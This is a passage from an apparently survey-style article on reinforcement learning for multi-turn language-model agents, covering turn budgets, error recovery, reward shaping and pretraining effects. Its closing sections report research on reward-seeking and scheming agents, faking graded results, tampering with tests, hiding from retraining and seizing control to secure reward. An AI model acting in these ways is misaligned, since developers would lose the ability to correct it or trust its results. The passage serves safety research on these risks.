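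Zhu's team therefore proposed BudgetMix, which keeps the outcome reward and varies the interaction budget during training. For each group of attempts, it picks a limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full number of turns. The prompt gives the agent its total and remaining turns, and an agent that runs out of turns gets no reward. A tight limit leaves little room for repairs, so the early actions have to be good.

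Averaged over tasks, model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix beat training with a fixed limit by 7.5 percentage points when agents had a quarter of the turns, 5.3 points with half and 4.0 with three quarters. With all the turns, the gains were between 1.0 and 1.6 points on each task. On DeepCoder-MT with a quarter of the turns, BudgetMix raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO from 31.5% to 45.5%, slightly above the base model's 42.8%. Single actions also stopped getting worse during training. The standard agents therefore did poorly under tight limits partly because of how they were trained.

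Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, reached a similar conclusion with other models and tasks. They set limits on turns, tokens or tool calls. Agents trained only for task success outperformed the untrained models but were still weak at finishing within a stated limit. Agents that also lost reward for exceeding the limit learned to adjust to it. They made about 1.9 tool calls per turn when limited to 10 turns and about 1.5 or 1.6 when limited to 32. The agent trained only for success made about one call per turn whatever the limit.

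These agents also did well with limits they had not seen in training and on a different benchmark. BudgetMix cuts off an attempt when its turns run out, but Lamb and colleagues found that letting an attempt run over the limit and then giving it no reward worked better. They attribute this to the agent also learning from the actions it took after the limit.

An agent that habitually keeps correcting its work can take more turns and also fail more often. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared command-line agents trained on trajectories of different lengths. The agent trained on the longest trajectories was the most persistent on tasks that require recovery. On an easier task with a text editor, it succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts and averaged 23.1 rounds per attempt, while an agent trained on shorter trajectories succeeded in 5 of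 8 and averaged 13.0. Eight attempts is a small sample, but persistence also hurt in some failed runs on another easy task, where the agent had a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem, and broke the script while trying to fix it.

### Why more turns did not help the search agents

In the search experiment by Zhai and colleagues, extra turns did not widen the trained agent's lead. On bridge questions, it led by 4 questions with one search, 4 with two, 2 with three and 4 with five. Both models leveled off at two searches, so the researchers concluded that training had not taught the agent to chain more searches together.

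Differences between the tasks could account for this. Bridge questions take only two steps, so small improvements at each step compound little. Raising the chance of a correct step from 0.7 to 0.95 makes a two-step success 1.8 times as likely, but a 40-step success 200,000 times as likely.

There was also little to repair. A poor search uses up one round but leaves the paragraphs unchanged, whereas a wrong move in FrozenLake changes the agent's position and a bad edit to a program leaves a fault in it. Recovery also requires some sign of a mistake, and the search agent got less of this feedback. Failed unit tests show an agent that its program is wrong, but the search tool returned its best match whether or not it was useful, and the agent was not told when its final answer was wrong.

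These explanations come from comparing two experiments with different models, amounts of training and numbers of attempts. Training a search agent on questions that need ten linked facts would be a better test. If length is what matters, the trained agent's lead should grow with the number of searches allowed.

### New behavior or old behavior made reliable

At the level of single steps, error recovery seems to be something the base model could already do and training made more reliable. The base model corrected 27.2% of the failed function calls and, starting from the damaged states, finished 38.6% of the FrozenLake tasks and 22.9% of the programming tasks. Training raised each rate by less than a factor of two. Recovery may not need a separate skill. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on existing commercial and open models recovered from 725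 of 1,403 errors without outside help. In 172 of those cases, the agent showed no sign of noticing the error and got past it by continuing with the task. The developers had already trained these models heavily, though, so the figures do not show what a purely pretrained model would do.

The case for new behavior is stronger over a whole trajectory. Suppose a task requires eight corrections in a row and each succeeds at the rate measured on BFCL. The base model would make all eight in about 3 of 100,000 attempts, and the trained model in about 90. In 128 attempts, the base model would have a 0.4% chance of at least one success and the trained model about 10%. With a limit of 128 attempts, training has added a task to what the agent can do on the strong reading of "only reweights", but not on the weak reading.

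The two accounts agree on the measurements but differ over whether to analyze single steps or whole trajectories. The trajectory is what matters when deciding whether an agent can be left to run a long task, but the steps matter more when asking where a behavior came from, because they show that the base model supplied the parts. "Why long-horizon rewards might select for goal-directedness" considers whether a habit of recovering from disturbances is also a sign of goal-directedness.

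Zhu and colleagues drew 16 actions from each model at every error state but compared only the averages. Comparing the best of the base model's 16 with what the trained model typically does could show whether training also added new steps. If the base model's best action is usually as good, it could already make the repairs, only less reliably. A repair that the base model never produces in hundreds of tries at the same state would be much harder to describe as old behavior.

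## How untried behavior and knowledge of the environment get into the weights

An outcome reward can strengthen an action only if the agent took that action in some attempt. If the agent never tries the right repair to a program, training has no success to reinforce, no matter how informative the error messages are. Developers can bring about the first successes in several ways. Some methods also train the model on the observations themselves, which affects what knowledge of the environment the weights store.

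### Actions the agent never takes

For one task, the average update is roughly a sum over every attempt the policy could make:

Σ<sub>τ</sub> p<sub>π</sub>(τ | x) · A(τ) · ∇ log p<sub>π</sub>(τ | x)

Here A(τ) is the attempt's advantage, and the last factor is the change in the weights that makes the attempt more likely. Each attempt counts in proportion to its probability. In an actual run, an attempt contributes only if the policy samples it, just as a trait could not spread in Soubki and colleagues' toy policy if no action had it.

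How much this matters depends on how rare the behavior is. A solution with a 5% chance per attempt turns up in about a third of groups of eight attempts, and one with a 0.1% chance turns up in fewer than 1%. Zhai and colleagues made 80 attempts at each training question, so a solution that stayed at 0.1% would have had about an 8% chance of turning up at all.

Training can indirectly make an untried behavior more likely, because all of a model's behavior depends on the same weights. In the string-function experiment, practicing nested pairs of functions made the model better at deeper nesting, which it had never practiced.

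*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this limit in agents that operate a desktop computer. These agents can work from screenshots by clicking and typing, or call a text tool that, for example, edits a spreadsheet directly. The paper's reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, had a usable tool on 230 of 309 benchmark tasks but called one on only about a quarter of those. Tools could have helped with 16 of the 17 tasks in the video player VLC, but the model never called one on any of them.

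Fan and colleagues trained the model with groups of eight attempts of up to 50 steps. Success earned 1 and failure −1, with small deductions for long attempts. Of the 172 tasks available for training, only 74 produced groups with both successes and failures, and they left out the rest. Outcome rewards alone raised accuracy on the training tasks, but no setting they tried raised it on other tasks. They attribute this to the sparse reward, a single score for up to 50 steps, and to the model never sampling successful calls to the harder tools, which meant training could not reinforce them.

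In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) saw a similar pattern in Countdown, where a model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, for example (99 − 11) / (48 − 46) = 44. The model could check its arithmetic with a calculator, which the base model had learned to call through supervised fine-tuning. The table shows results on 1,024 problems not in the training data.

| | Correct on one attempt (%) | No correct answer in 16 attempts (%) |
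|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.8 | 26.3 |
| Trained with RLOO | 56.6 | 26.0 |
| Trained with DAPO | 66.0 | 23.4 |

RLOO scores each attempt against the average of the others in its group. It raised single-attempt accuracy by 21 points but left the share of problems with no correct answer almost unchanged. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail and draws new ones. It discarded 60.7% of its groups in this run and cut the share of unsolved problems by three points. Because these were new problems, the last column measures how far the gains carried over to problems the base model could not solve. It measures the missing gradient in training only indirectly.

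### Bonuses and easier tasks

A bonus can reinforce part of a behavior before the agent completes a fully successful attempt. Fan and colleagues added 0.1 to the advantage of a step if the agent made a tool call that ran without error, did more than read data and had not occurred earlier in the attempt. The agent received the bonus whether or not it finished the task. The outcome reward, spread over the attempt, came to only about 0.07 per step, so the bonus was the stronger signal. Within 23 training steps, the agent's rate of tool use on spreadsheet tasks rose from 3% to 33%.

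Accuracy on held-out tasks did not improve. Nearly every call ran, but none of the 23 pattern-based find-and-replace calls or 16 format conversions did what the task needed. The tool server reported success even when a search matched nothing, so the agent had no sign of the mistake. With the bonus, the agent often made a call that it had previously made only occasionally. The bonus rewarded useless calls as much as useful ones, and it did not teach the agent to use the harder tools correctly.

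Fan and colleagues also tried training the agent to imitate its own better attempts and adding tool documentation to the prompt. Both changes increased tool use without improving accuracy. They conclude that the agent lacks data on what the tools do, and propose using demonstrations from a stronger model next.

Another approach is a curriculum, which starts the agent on tasks it can sometimes solve. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.7 almost never completes a 40-step task, but it completes a 5-step task 17% of the time, often enough to learn from. Practice on short tasks may then make each step reliable enough for the agent to begin completing the long one. *SENTINEL* (2026) automatically generates new tasks from the current policy's failures. Starting with short tasks assumes that these teach every skill the long task needs, and the experiments with controlled pretraining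 described below suggest that this can be false.

### Credit from the environment's messages

Environment messages often show whether a step worked. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the reply "Nothing happens" usually means the agent has wasted a turn. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, use these replies to give the steps of an attempt different amounts of credit. A step scores −1 if the reply contains a failure phrase, +1 if it contains a progress phrase such as "You pick up", and 0 otherwise. A history score adds a penalty if the last few replies all signaled failure, and a smaller penalty if none signaled progress.

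The method, EFCA, combines the two scores into a credit C<sub>t</sub> for step t and multiplies the step's return, meaning its share of the later reward, by

w<sub>t</sub> = 1 + λC<sub>t</sub>

where λ sets the strength and fixed bounds keep the weight from becoming extreme. Suppose λC<sub>t</sub> is 0.4 for a useful step and −0.4 for a wasted one. In a successful attempt where both steps have a return of 1, the useful step now counts for 1.4 and the wasted one for 0.6.

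In a failed attempt with a return of 0, both steps still count for 0, because their weights are multiplied by the return. If every attempt in a group fails and earns nothing, EFCA therefore has no more signal than GRPO. It can help an agent learn more from its successes, but it cannot produce the first success.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, EFCA solved 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 92.0% for HGPO, the method it modifies. It solved 91.4% without the reply score and 91.0% without the history score, both slightly below HGPO, so neither score helped alone. Huo and colleagues list identical HGPO results for the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, which makes at least one of the comparisons doubtful. On WebShop, a simulated online store, EFCA succeeded less often than the GraphGPO method (75.9% against 78.7%), though the products it bought matched the requests slightly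 better.

### Hints and fuller observations

Developers can also change the environment so that the agent succeeds more often during training. *Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) adds two kinds of information to the feedback. Action guidance suggests what to do next, such as entering the laboratory. Observation enrichment describes more of the situation, such as that part of a circuit still has no power.

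In a pilot study on SciWorld, a text game of school science experiments, guidance worked best early in an attempt and early in training, while enrichment worked best late in both. The researchers therefore gave guidance for the first 100 training steps, then enriched the observations for the next 100. They added the extra information half the time, so the agent also practised without it, and they tested all agents in the ordinary environment.

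A hint gets past the zero-gradient limit because the agent reads it as an observation, takes an action it would otherwise rarely take and sometimes succeeds. Training then makes that action more likely after a history containing the hint, and some of the effect carries over to histories without it. All attempts in a group should receive the same feedback. When feedback varied within groups, success rates fluctuated sharply, probably because an attempt's advantage then depended partly on which feedback it got.

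Across two sizes of Qwen3 and three training algorithms, the richer feedback raised the average score on SciWorld and the function-calling benchmark BFCL by 2.8 percentage points. On SciWorld, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 3.9% of tasks before training, 28.9% after ordinary GRPO and 34.4% after GRPO with richer feedback. These are each model's best scores during training, so they are somewhat optimistic. Some scores fell. On BFCL tasks where the user had left out necessary information, one model dropped from 41% to 34%, and the researchers suspect that hints had made it too ready to act instead of asking for what was missing.

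The method failed on AppWorld, where agents write code to complete tasks across several apps. A hint helps only if the agent can then finish the rest of the task, and neither model earned any reward in training, even with richer feedback, so neither could learn.

### Training the model to predict observations

All of these methods still learn from the agent's actions alone. An agent's attempts also record how the environment responded to each action, and masking keeps this record out of the loss. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, put it back in with two extra losses:

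L = L<sub>RL</sub> + λ<sub>SP</sub>L<sub>SP</sub> + λ<sub>ID</sub>L<sub>ID</sub>

L<sub>RL</sub> is the usual reinforcement learning loss. State prediction trains the model to write the next observation, given the current one and the action:

L<sub>SP</sub> = −log p(o<sub>t+1</sub> | o<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)

Inverse dynamics trains the model to name the action that led from one observation to the next:

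L<sub>ID</sub> = −log p(a<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>t</sub>, o<sub>t+1</sub>)

For example, if the agent opens a fridge in ALFWorld, state prediction trains it to write out what it finds inside, and inverse dynamics trains it to infer from the descriptions before and after the action that it opened the fridge. Neither loss depends on the reward, so the model still learns how the environment behaves from a group in which every attempt fails. This does not directly make an untried action more likely.

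The weights λ<sub>SP</sub> and λ<sub>ID</sub> start at 0.1 or 0.2 and shrink to zero over training, so the updates emphasize prediction early and reward later. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models trained with GRPO or its variant GiGPO, averaged over three runs.

| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld, reward only | ALFWorld, with EnvRL | WebShop, reward only | WebShop, with EnvRL |
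|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 72.8 | 77.4 | 56.8 | 67.0 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.8 | 67.4 | 74.2 |
| 7B, GRPO | 77.6 | 80.4 | 66.1 | 68.6 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 90.8 | 94.5 | 75.2 | 76.3 |

EnvRL helped in every case, but several of the gains for the larger model are smaller than the variation between runs. Results from different laboratories are also hard to compare. Huo and colleagues report a WebShop score of 71.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO, higher than the 67.0% that Wang and colleagues reached with EnvRL.

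The weights on the extra losses have to stay small. With a starting weight of 0.4, the smaller model trained with GRPO did about as well as with no extra losses (72.3% on ALFWorld and 57.8% on WebShop). Keeping the weights constant lowered scores by three to four points compared with shrinking them. On ALFWorld tasks with unfamiliar rooms and objects, EnvRL added between 2.5 and 3.7 points, so the models had learned more than the details of their training rooms. Wang and colleagues also found a measurable gain when they used only 1/128 of the recorded transitions for the extra losses, another sign that the benefit does not come mainly from memorizing particular observations.

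### Learning from feedback without a reward

*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* goes further and drops the task reward. Its method, SELF, combines a loss for predicting feedback with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has more information. Suppose an agent calls a booking function with a date in the wrong format, and the environment returns an error naming the right one. The copy, called the teacher, reads the error and then computes how probable each token of the call should have been. With hindsight, it favors the right format. Training moves the agent, which has not seen the error at that point, toward the teacher's probabilities:

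L = λ<sub>o</sub> · (prediction loss) + λ<sub>a</sub> · D<sub>KL</sub>(agent ‖ teacher)

D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the agent's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's across all possible tokens, including those the agent didn't write. Minimizing it can therefore make the right date format more likely even if the agent never tried it, which outcome rewards cannot do directly. The effect is weak for tokens to which the agent gives very low probability, because this form of D<sub>KL</sub> weights each token by the agent's own probability.

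The table gives Qwen3-4B-Instruct's results from tests of each part of the loss on customer-service tasks from the Retail section of τ-bench. Dashes mark combinations without a reported figure.

| Training | Tasks solved in 4 attempts (%) | Feedback predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.2 | 32 |
| Prediction loss only | 20.1 | 37 |
| Self-distillation only | 29.4 | – |
| Both (SELF) | 38.7 | 73 |
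| GRPO with a task reward | 33.3 | – |

Training only on prediction made the agent worse than the base model. The drop was larger on AppWorld, from 16.7% of tasks solved to 5.5%, and prediction did not improve there either. Combining the two losses beat GRPO by about five percentage points on τ-bench and by 3.6 on AppWorld (32.1% against 28.6%), even though GRPO used a reward and the combined method did not. An 8-billion-parameter model showed gains of similar size.

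Knowing how an environment responds is evidently not enough to act well in it. In both EnvRL and SELF, predicting observations helped only when combined with a signal about which actions to take. SELF also shows that an agent can learn from feedback when no verifier exists, which weakens the idea that agents can learn only from rewards. But these experiments compare success rates with at most four attempts per task, so they cannot show whether the trained agents solved any task that the base model would have failed in hundreds of attempts.

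### What masked observations leave behind

An agent might also learn about its environment under ordinary training, where masking excludes observations from the loss. Yuan and colleagues tested this with a simulated file system from BFCL. In the ordinary environment, commands such as creating or moving a file return a short standard output. In the enriched version, the output also gives the full path of the current folder. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B models from several points late in training to predict the output of eight file commands, choosing each time between the ordinary output and the enriched one.

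Models trained with enriched feedback gave the enriched output a steadily higher probability during training, even when tested in the ordinary environment. Models trained normally continued to give the ordinary output a higher probability. The enriched models had therefore stored information about their training environment in their weights, although the loss never included observation tokens. This may have happened as in the password example, with the agent copying a path from the output into its own reasoning or commands.

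The probe only has the model choose between two given answers for eight commands. A model could prefer the enriched output merely because of its exposure to longer outputs containing paths. The probe also does not show that the agent uses this knowledge when solving tasks. The enriched models solved more tasks in the ordinary environment, but better exploration during training could explain that.

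The enriched output is also the wrong answer in the ordinary environment. The models were predicting what the environment they had trained in would output, even though they were now in a different one. A stronger test would change how a command works after training and check whether the agent follows the new output or its old expectation.

### Models with known pretraining data

The file-system probe comes close to showing that training added information, because the researchers made up the enriched outputs. For most abilities, only an experiment that controls the pretraining data can show that the base model lacked the ability. Abdulsalam and colleagues ran such an experiment on single-turn problems, and their model learned to merge steps that its pretraining data had always kept separate.

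In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) pretrained a randomly initialized model on an invented crafting game, in which an agent combines items step by step to make a target item. The prompt lists the items but not the recipes, so the model has to store the recipes in its weights. Short tasks take 1 to 5 steps, middle tasks 6 to 8, and long tasks 9 or more. The test tasks used new combinations of familiar items.

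A model pretrained only on short tasks solved 93% of new short tasks within eight attempts, but 0.8% of middle tasks and none of the long ones. Adding just 5% of the middle-task data raised its score on middle tasks to 52%. Long tasks needed more data:

| Pretraining data | Long tasks solved in 8 attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Short tasks only | 0.0 |
| Short and middle tasks | 2.7 |
| Short and middle tasks, 5% of long-task data | 11.5 |
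| Short and middle tasks, 50% of long-task data | 78.5 |

Small errors at each step cannot explain the zero success rate. The short-only model succeeded in about 90% of its attempts at short tasks, which average three steps, so it got each step right about 96% of the time. At that rate, it should have finished a nine-step task more than two thirds of the time. It could do the individual steps but had not learned to connect them over a longer task. A curriculum of short tasks would have to teach that skill.

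The exact percentages deserve some caution. The success rate per attempt on middle tasks fell from 88% to 42% with 5% of the long-task data added, but was 88% again with 50% added. Changes this large suggest that separate training runs can differ considerably for reasons unrelated to the data mixture.

Another comparison supports the idea behind the prediction losses. One model learned to write out what each combination of items would produce before acting, while another learned only the actions. The first model succeeded more often at every task length, by 46 percentage points on long tasks. It learned to predict results as part of choosing an action, whereas the prediction-only version of SELF learned prediction and action selection separately.

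Men and colleagues then trained such models further with GRPO and with on-policy distillation, where a teacher model scores every token that the agent writes. They found that this further training was unnecessary, effective or unsupported, depending on task length and the quality of the pretraining data. Distillation still helped with longer tasks and poorer data than GRPO could handle. They attribute the difference to GRPO's sparse rewards, which push some updates in the wrong direction, while a good teacher gives more consistent updates. This fits the zero-gradient limit, since a model pretrained on poor data rarely completes a long task and so gives GRPO little to reinforce.

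Men and colleagues also tried to teach a model new recipes by distillation from a teacher that knew different ones. The teacher was accurate, but the model lost some of its existing knowledge and did not fully learn the new recipes. In their experiments, general ways of planning were easier to strengthen after pretraining than specific knowledge of how an environment works. They suggest this is because facts like recipes require precise changes to the weights, while reinforcement learning makes only small ones.

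A larger experiment also found that pretraining data affects how well reinforcement learning works. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares base models pretrained with and without records of agents using tools, then given the same supervised preparation and reinforcement learning. The model with agentic data trained more stably and performed better. Its developers took some of that data from earlier reinforcement learning runs, so behavior and observations from one round of training became pretraining text for the next model. A behavior that reinforcement learning strengthens in such a model may therefore have come from an earlier agent's experience, even though a comparison with the model's base would treat it as already present.

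## Why long-horizon rewards might select for goal-directedness

The experiments so far concern what trained agents can do. Whether training also gives them goals depends on what counts as having a goal. Under a behavioral definition, an agent is goal-directed if it tends to reach the same outcome from varied and disturbed starting points by adapting its actions. Researchers can measure this without looking inside the model.

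To test whether the agent that repairs the date function adapts to disturbances, a researcher can compare how often it produces a working program with and without interference. The researcher might rename the file, undo an edit or disable the test command partway through. A script that blindly replays the actions of one successful attempt serves as a baseline. If the agent succeeds in 80% of ordinary attempts and 60% of disturbed ones, while the script drops from 80% to 5%, the 55-point gap under disturbance comes from adapting. Zhu and colleagues ran similar tests by inserting errors into agents' work, and the trained agents recovered more often than their base models.

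### Persistence, reward-seeking and lasting aims

An agent could pass such a test for several reasons, which discussions of goal-directedness often fail to distinguish. An agent with competent persistence can keep working toward whatever outcome its current instructions name, but drops that outcome once the task ends. An agent with a preference for reward or approval does what it believes the grader will score highly, and cares about the task only as far as the score depends on it. An agent with a lasting aim pursues the same outcome across tasks and settings, including settings where nobody asked for it.

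An obstacle does not separate these, since all three kinds of agent would look for a way around it. Other changes do:

| Change | Competent persistence | Preference for reward | Lasting aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user replaces the task with another | Pursues the new outcome | Pursues whatever the grader now scores | Cooperates as far as this serves the aim |
| The agent learns that the grader accepts a faked result | Still does the task | Fakes the result | Depends on which choice serves the aim |
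| No task and no grader are in view | Pursues nothing in particular | Unclear | Still works toward the aim |

The "unclear" entry follows *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, which finds it ambiguous how an agent that cares only about reward would act when its picture of the situation contains no reward. The essay also describes an "honest test" for such agents, in which developers truthfully offer the agent full control over its own training in an isolated setup and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. However, the agent might not believe the offer, and training against the test could teach it to disbelieve it.

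### From long episodes to lasting aims

Long episodes favor persistence because errors compound. Repairing mistakes improves an agent's chances only a little in a two-step task but greatly in a 40-step one. An outcome reward depends only on the result, so training reinforces planning, checking and recovery when they contribute to success, and they contribute more often in long episodes.

The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that rewarding outcomes strengthens consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions for their expected results. It also argues that in a capable model, such reasoning tends to lead to the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, whatever the final goal.

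None of this yet gives an agent a lasting aim, because the outcome it works toward changes from task to task. An agent may have to repair a date function in one episode and find a film director's nationality in the next. Only the habit of working toward whatever the prompt asks for stays constant, and that habit is competent persistence. Hubinger's argument that affecting the world over long periods requires a coherent agent with long-term aims also doesn't show that those aims would outlast the agent's instructions. An agent could take a long-term objective from its instructions, plan around it for months and abandon it when the instructions change.

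Concluding that the agent will develop lasting aims therefore requires an extra premise, which the length of episodes does not establish. One possible premise is that the training tasks share some outcome, such as passing tests or earning money, so that pursuing it is rewarded in almost all of them. The agent might then keep pursuing that outcome outside training. Another is that the agent already has an aim of its own and seeks reward as a means to it, for example by behaving well so that developers deploy it. Training would then reinforce the aim together with the good behavior.

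Redwood Research gives a reason to doubt the second candidate. An agent that behaves well only to serve a later aim needs extra reasoning, roughly "earn reward for now, unless something else serves the aim better". If the exception never comes up in training, this reasoning does nothing useful and may fade, leaving an agent that simply pursues reward. A counting argument, however, favors the second candidate. Almost any long-term aim would give an agent a motive to do well in training, so there are many more such aims than ways of wanting reward.

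Longer episodes can make a reward-seeking agent more dangerous, even if it has no aims beyond the episode. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which may span several transcripts. An agent rewarded after building one piece of software has little time for drastic plans. If the agent regards a whole deployment as one episode, seizing control of its surroundings becomes a more realistic way to secure the reward.

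### Selection from a starting tendency

The behavioral selection model is a general account of how training could favor any of these motives. It describes an agent's behavior as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the agent that influence its actions. Examples include a habit of rerunning the tests after each edit and a tendency to consider what the grader will reward. A pattern gains influence if the actions it produces cause training to strengthen it. Its final influence also depends on its prior, which is how strong it was before training.

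Redwood Research lists three families of motives that could produce nearly ideal training behavior. Fitness-seekers pursue reward itself or something close to it, such as being the version that developers deploy. Schemers pursue some further goal and earn reward as a means to it. The third family is a collection of narrow habits, each suited to some of the training tasks. All three earn about the same reward, so selection doesn't favor one over the others, and the result depends on the prior and on how easily the model can learn each one in training.

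Developers add a second round of selection when they test a model and retrain it if they dislike its behavior. Redwood Research warns that this could backfire. An agent that grabs reward whenever it can is fairly easy to notice, but an agent that aims to stay in use would give up some reward to avoid being noticed. Retraining may therefore remove the first kind of agent and leave the kind that hides.

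### A model of how reward-seeking could spread

*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns part of this account into equations. The post sorts each attempt by whether the model reasons about wanting reward. The average reward on one environment is then

R = p · s<sub>seek</sub> + (1 − p) · s<sub>local</sub>

Here p is the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking. The reward-seeking skill s<sub>seek</sub> is the average reward of those attempts, and the local skill s<sub>local</sub> is the average reward of the others, which rely on habits suited to that environment. All three lie between 0 and 1, so the model writes them as sigmoid functions of underlying numbers z, x and y that can take any value. Gradient ascent on R, with a learning speed α for each number, gives

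dz/dt = α<sub>z</sub> · p(1 − p) · (s<sub>seek</sub> − s<sub>local</sub>)

dx/dt = α<sub>x</sub> · p · s<sub>seek</sub>(1 − s<sub>seek</sub>)

dy/dt = α<sub>y</sub> · (1 − p) · s<sub>local</sub>(1 − s<sub>local</sub>)

Reward-seeking grows as long as it earns more reward than the local habits do. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the agent uses it, so rarely used skills improve slowly. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win either by starting with a large enough advantage or by improving quickly enough to overtake the local habits.

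Training in more environments favors reward-seeking if it carries over between them better than local skills do. Knowing the layout of one program doesn't help with another, but asking what the grader checks might help with both. If N identical environments share the reward-seeking habit completely and the local skills not at all, each environment adds to the same habit, so the model learns it N times as fast as it would in one.

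In this example with invented numbers, reward-seeking attempts succeed 80% of the time, a rate held fixed for simplicity. Local skill starts at 50% everywhere and improves with practice. The learning speeds α<sub>z</sub> and α<sub>y</sub> are equal, and 1% of attempts are reward-seeking at the start. Selection for reward-seeking stops when local skill reaches 80%, because reward-seeking then has no advantage. The table shows how common reward-seeking is at that point.

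| Environments | Reward-seeking attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 5.4% |
| 130 | 99% |

The threshold is sharp because reward-seeking grows faster the more often the agent already does it. It is about 123 environments, or about 1,200 with a starting rate of 0.1%. Letting the reward-seeking skill improve too would lower both numbers. In the post's own calculations, the number of environments needed also rises as the starting rate falls, following a roughly straight line on a log-log plot. This pattern held in simulations where environments differed in difficulty and similarity.

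The conclusion depends on reward-seeking starting with an advantage and carrying over between environments at least as well as local skill. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the clean division of attempts into two kinds and the separate learning of the two skills. In reality, an agent that reasons about the grader still needs to know how to program. One commenter objected that if reward-seeking only adds a layer on top of local skill, the extra reasoning may not be worthwhile. Another noted that arithmetic also carries over between environments. Diverse training could therefore equally favor general problem-solving. The post proposes testing the equations on language models built to have known skill gaps.

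### How initial tendencies affect the result

When two behaviors earn the same reward, which one survives can depend on where training started. Geodesic, a group that studies the effect of a model's state before reinforcement learning, illustrates this with a policy that chooses among three actions through a softmax. Gradient ascent changes the score θ<sub>i</sub> of action i at the rate

dθ<sub>i</sub>/dt = π<sub>i</sub> · (r<sub>i</sub> − r̄)

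where π<sub>i</sub> is the action's probability, r<sub>i</sub> its reward and r̄ the current average reward. If two actions both have the highest reward, they share the same advantage, but the more probable one gets the larger update. Its lead therefore keeps growing.

Suppose a policy succeeds honestly in 6% of attempts, succeeds by another route in 4% and fails in 90%. Both routes earn 1 and failure earns 0. When the failure rate has dropped to 1%, the equation gives 91% for the honest route and 8% for the other. The split among successes has gone from 60–40 to roughly 92–8, despite equal rewards. The ideal reweighting formula that Li and Liu describe would have kept it at 60–40, so the widening comes from gradient ascent on a softmax.

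Real training estimates the gradient from a few attempts at a time. In Geodesic's simulations, policies that started out equally likely to take either of two equally good actions drifted toward one of them, depending on which they happened to sample early. The drift varied more with smaller groups of attempts and larger updates.

Geodesic also considered a case with unequal rewards, where an honest method solves 80% of tasks and a hack, such as tampering with the tests, always earns the full reward. If 8% of attempts use the honest method at the start and 2% use the hack, the honest method's score at first rises about three times as fast, because the policy samples it four times as often. Once the honest method dominates, the average reward is near 0.8, so honest attempts earn about the average and hacks earn more. With enough further training, the hack takes over, so a good starting point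 only delays it in this model.

A reward based on behavior can't favor one motive over another if both produce the same behavior in training. Geodesic gave a policy an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking that produced identical behavior during training but different behavior elsewhere. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two looked the same throughout training, but in new situations only the run that began with mostly aligned thinking behaved well.

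Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced similar effects in small language models. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct on equal amounts of data from two invented characters, Alice and Bob, who answered multiple-choice science questions labeled A or B. Alice answered correctly on A and refused on B, and Bob did the reverse. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and so refused on B. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, even though the questions behind the two labels were identical.

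Another of their experiments started with a rarer tendency. The researchers labeled questions with years and built three characters, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The 2026 character supplied 5% of the fine-tuning examples. After one round of reinforcement learning on 2025 questions and another on 2026 questions, the model used that character 96% of the time. It still refused every 2027 question, because no character had answered one. Barzdukas and colleagues built the characters to be distinct and gave them explicit labels, and they don't expect natural failures to be this clean. Their results show that this kind of selection can happen in a language model, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

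### Characters learned in pretraining

The starting tendencies matter most if they include whole personalities. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that they do. In their account, a model learns in pretraining to imitate the many people and fictional characters in its text. Post-training then draws out and refines one of these, the Assistant, and most of what an AI assistant does follows from that character's traits.

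The three Anthropic researchers support this with cases where narrow training had surprisingly broad effects. Models that other researchers trained to write insecure code also began to express wishes to harm people, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. A character who slips flaws into code unasked is probably malicious, whereas one who does so on request is only following instructions. The Anthropic researchers also cite evidence that post-trained models reuse internal representations from pretraining, including those of character traits.

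On this account, outcome rewards over long episodes would bring out a determined, resourceful character, and the agent would have the aims such a character tends to have. Those aims might be bad, but they would be familiar. Whether training tasks share an outcome, the first premise above, would matter less than what sort of person the training behavior resembles.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of agency, by which they roughly mean having preferences about future states and acting to bring them about. At one end of the range they describe, the model is a neutral simulator and only its characters have aims. At the other, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant to serve them. In an intermediate case, training might add a simple mechanism for switching characters. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged could learn to change character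 whenever a user loses interest. The system would then steer toward engagement even though none of its characters had that aim.

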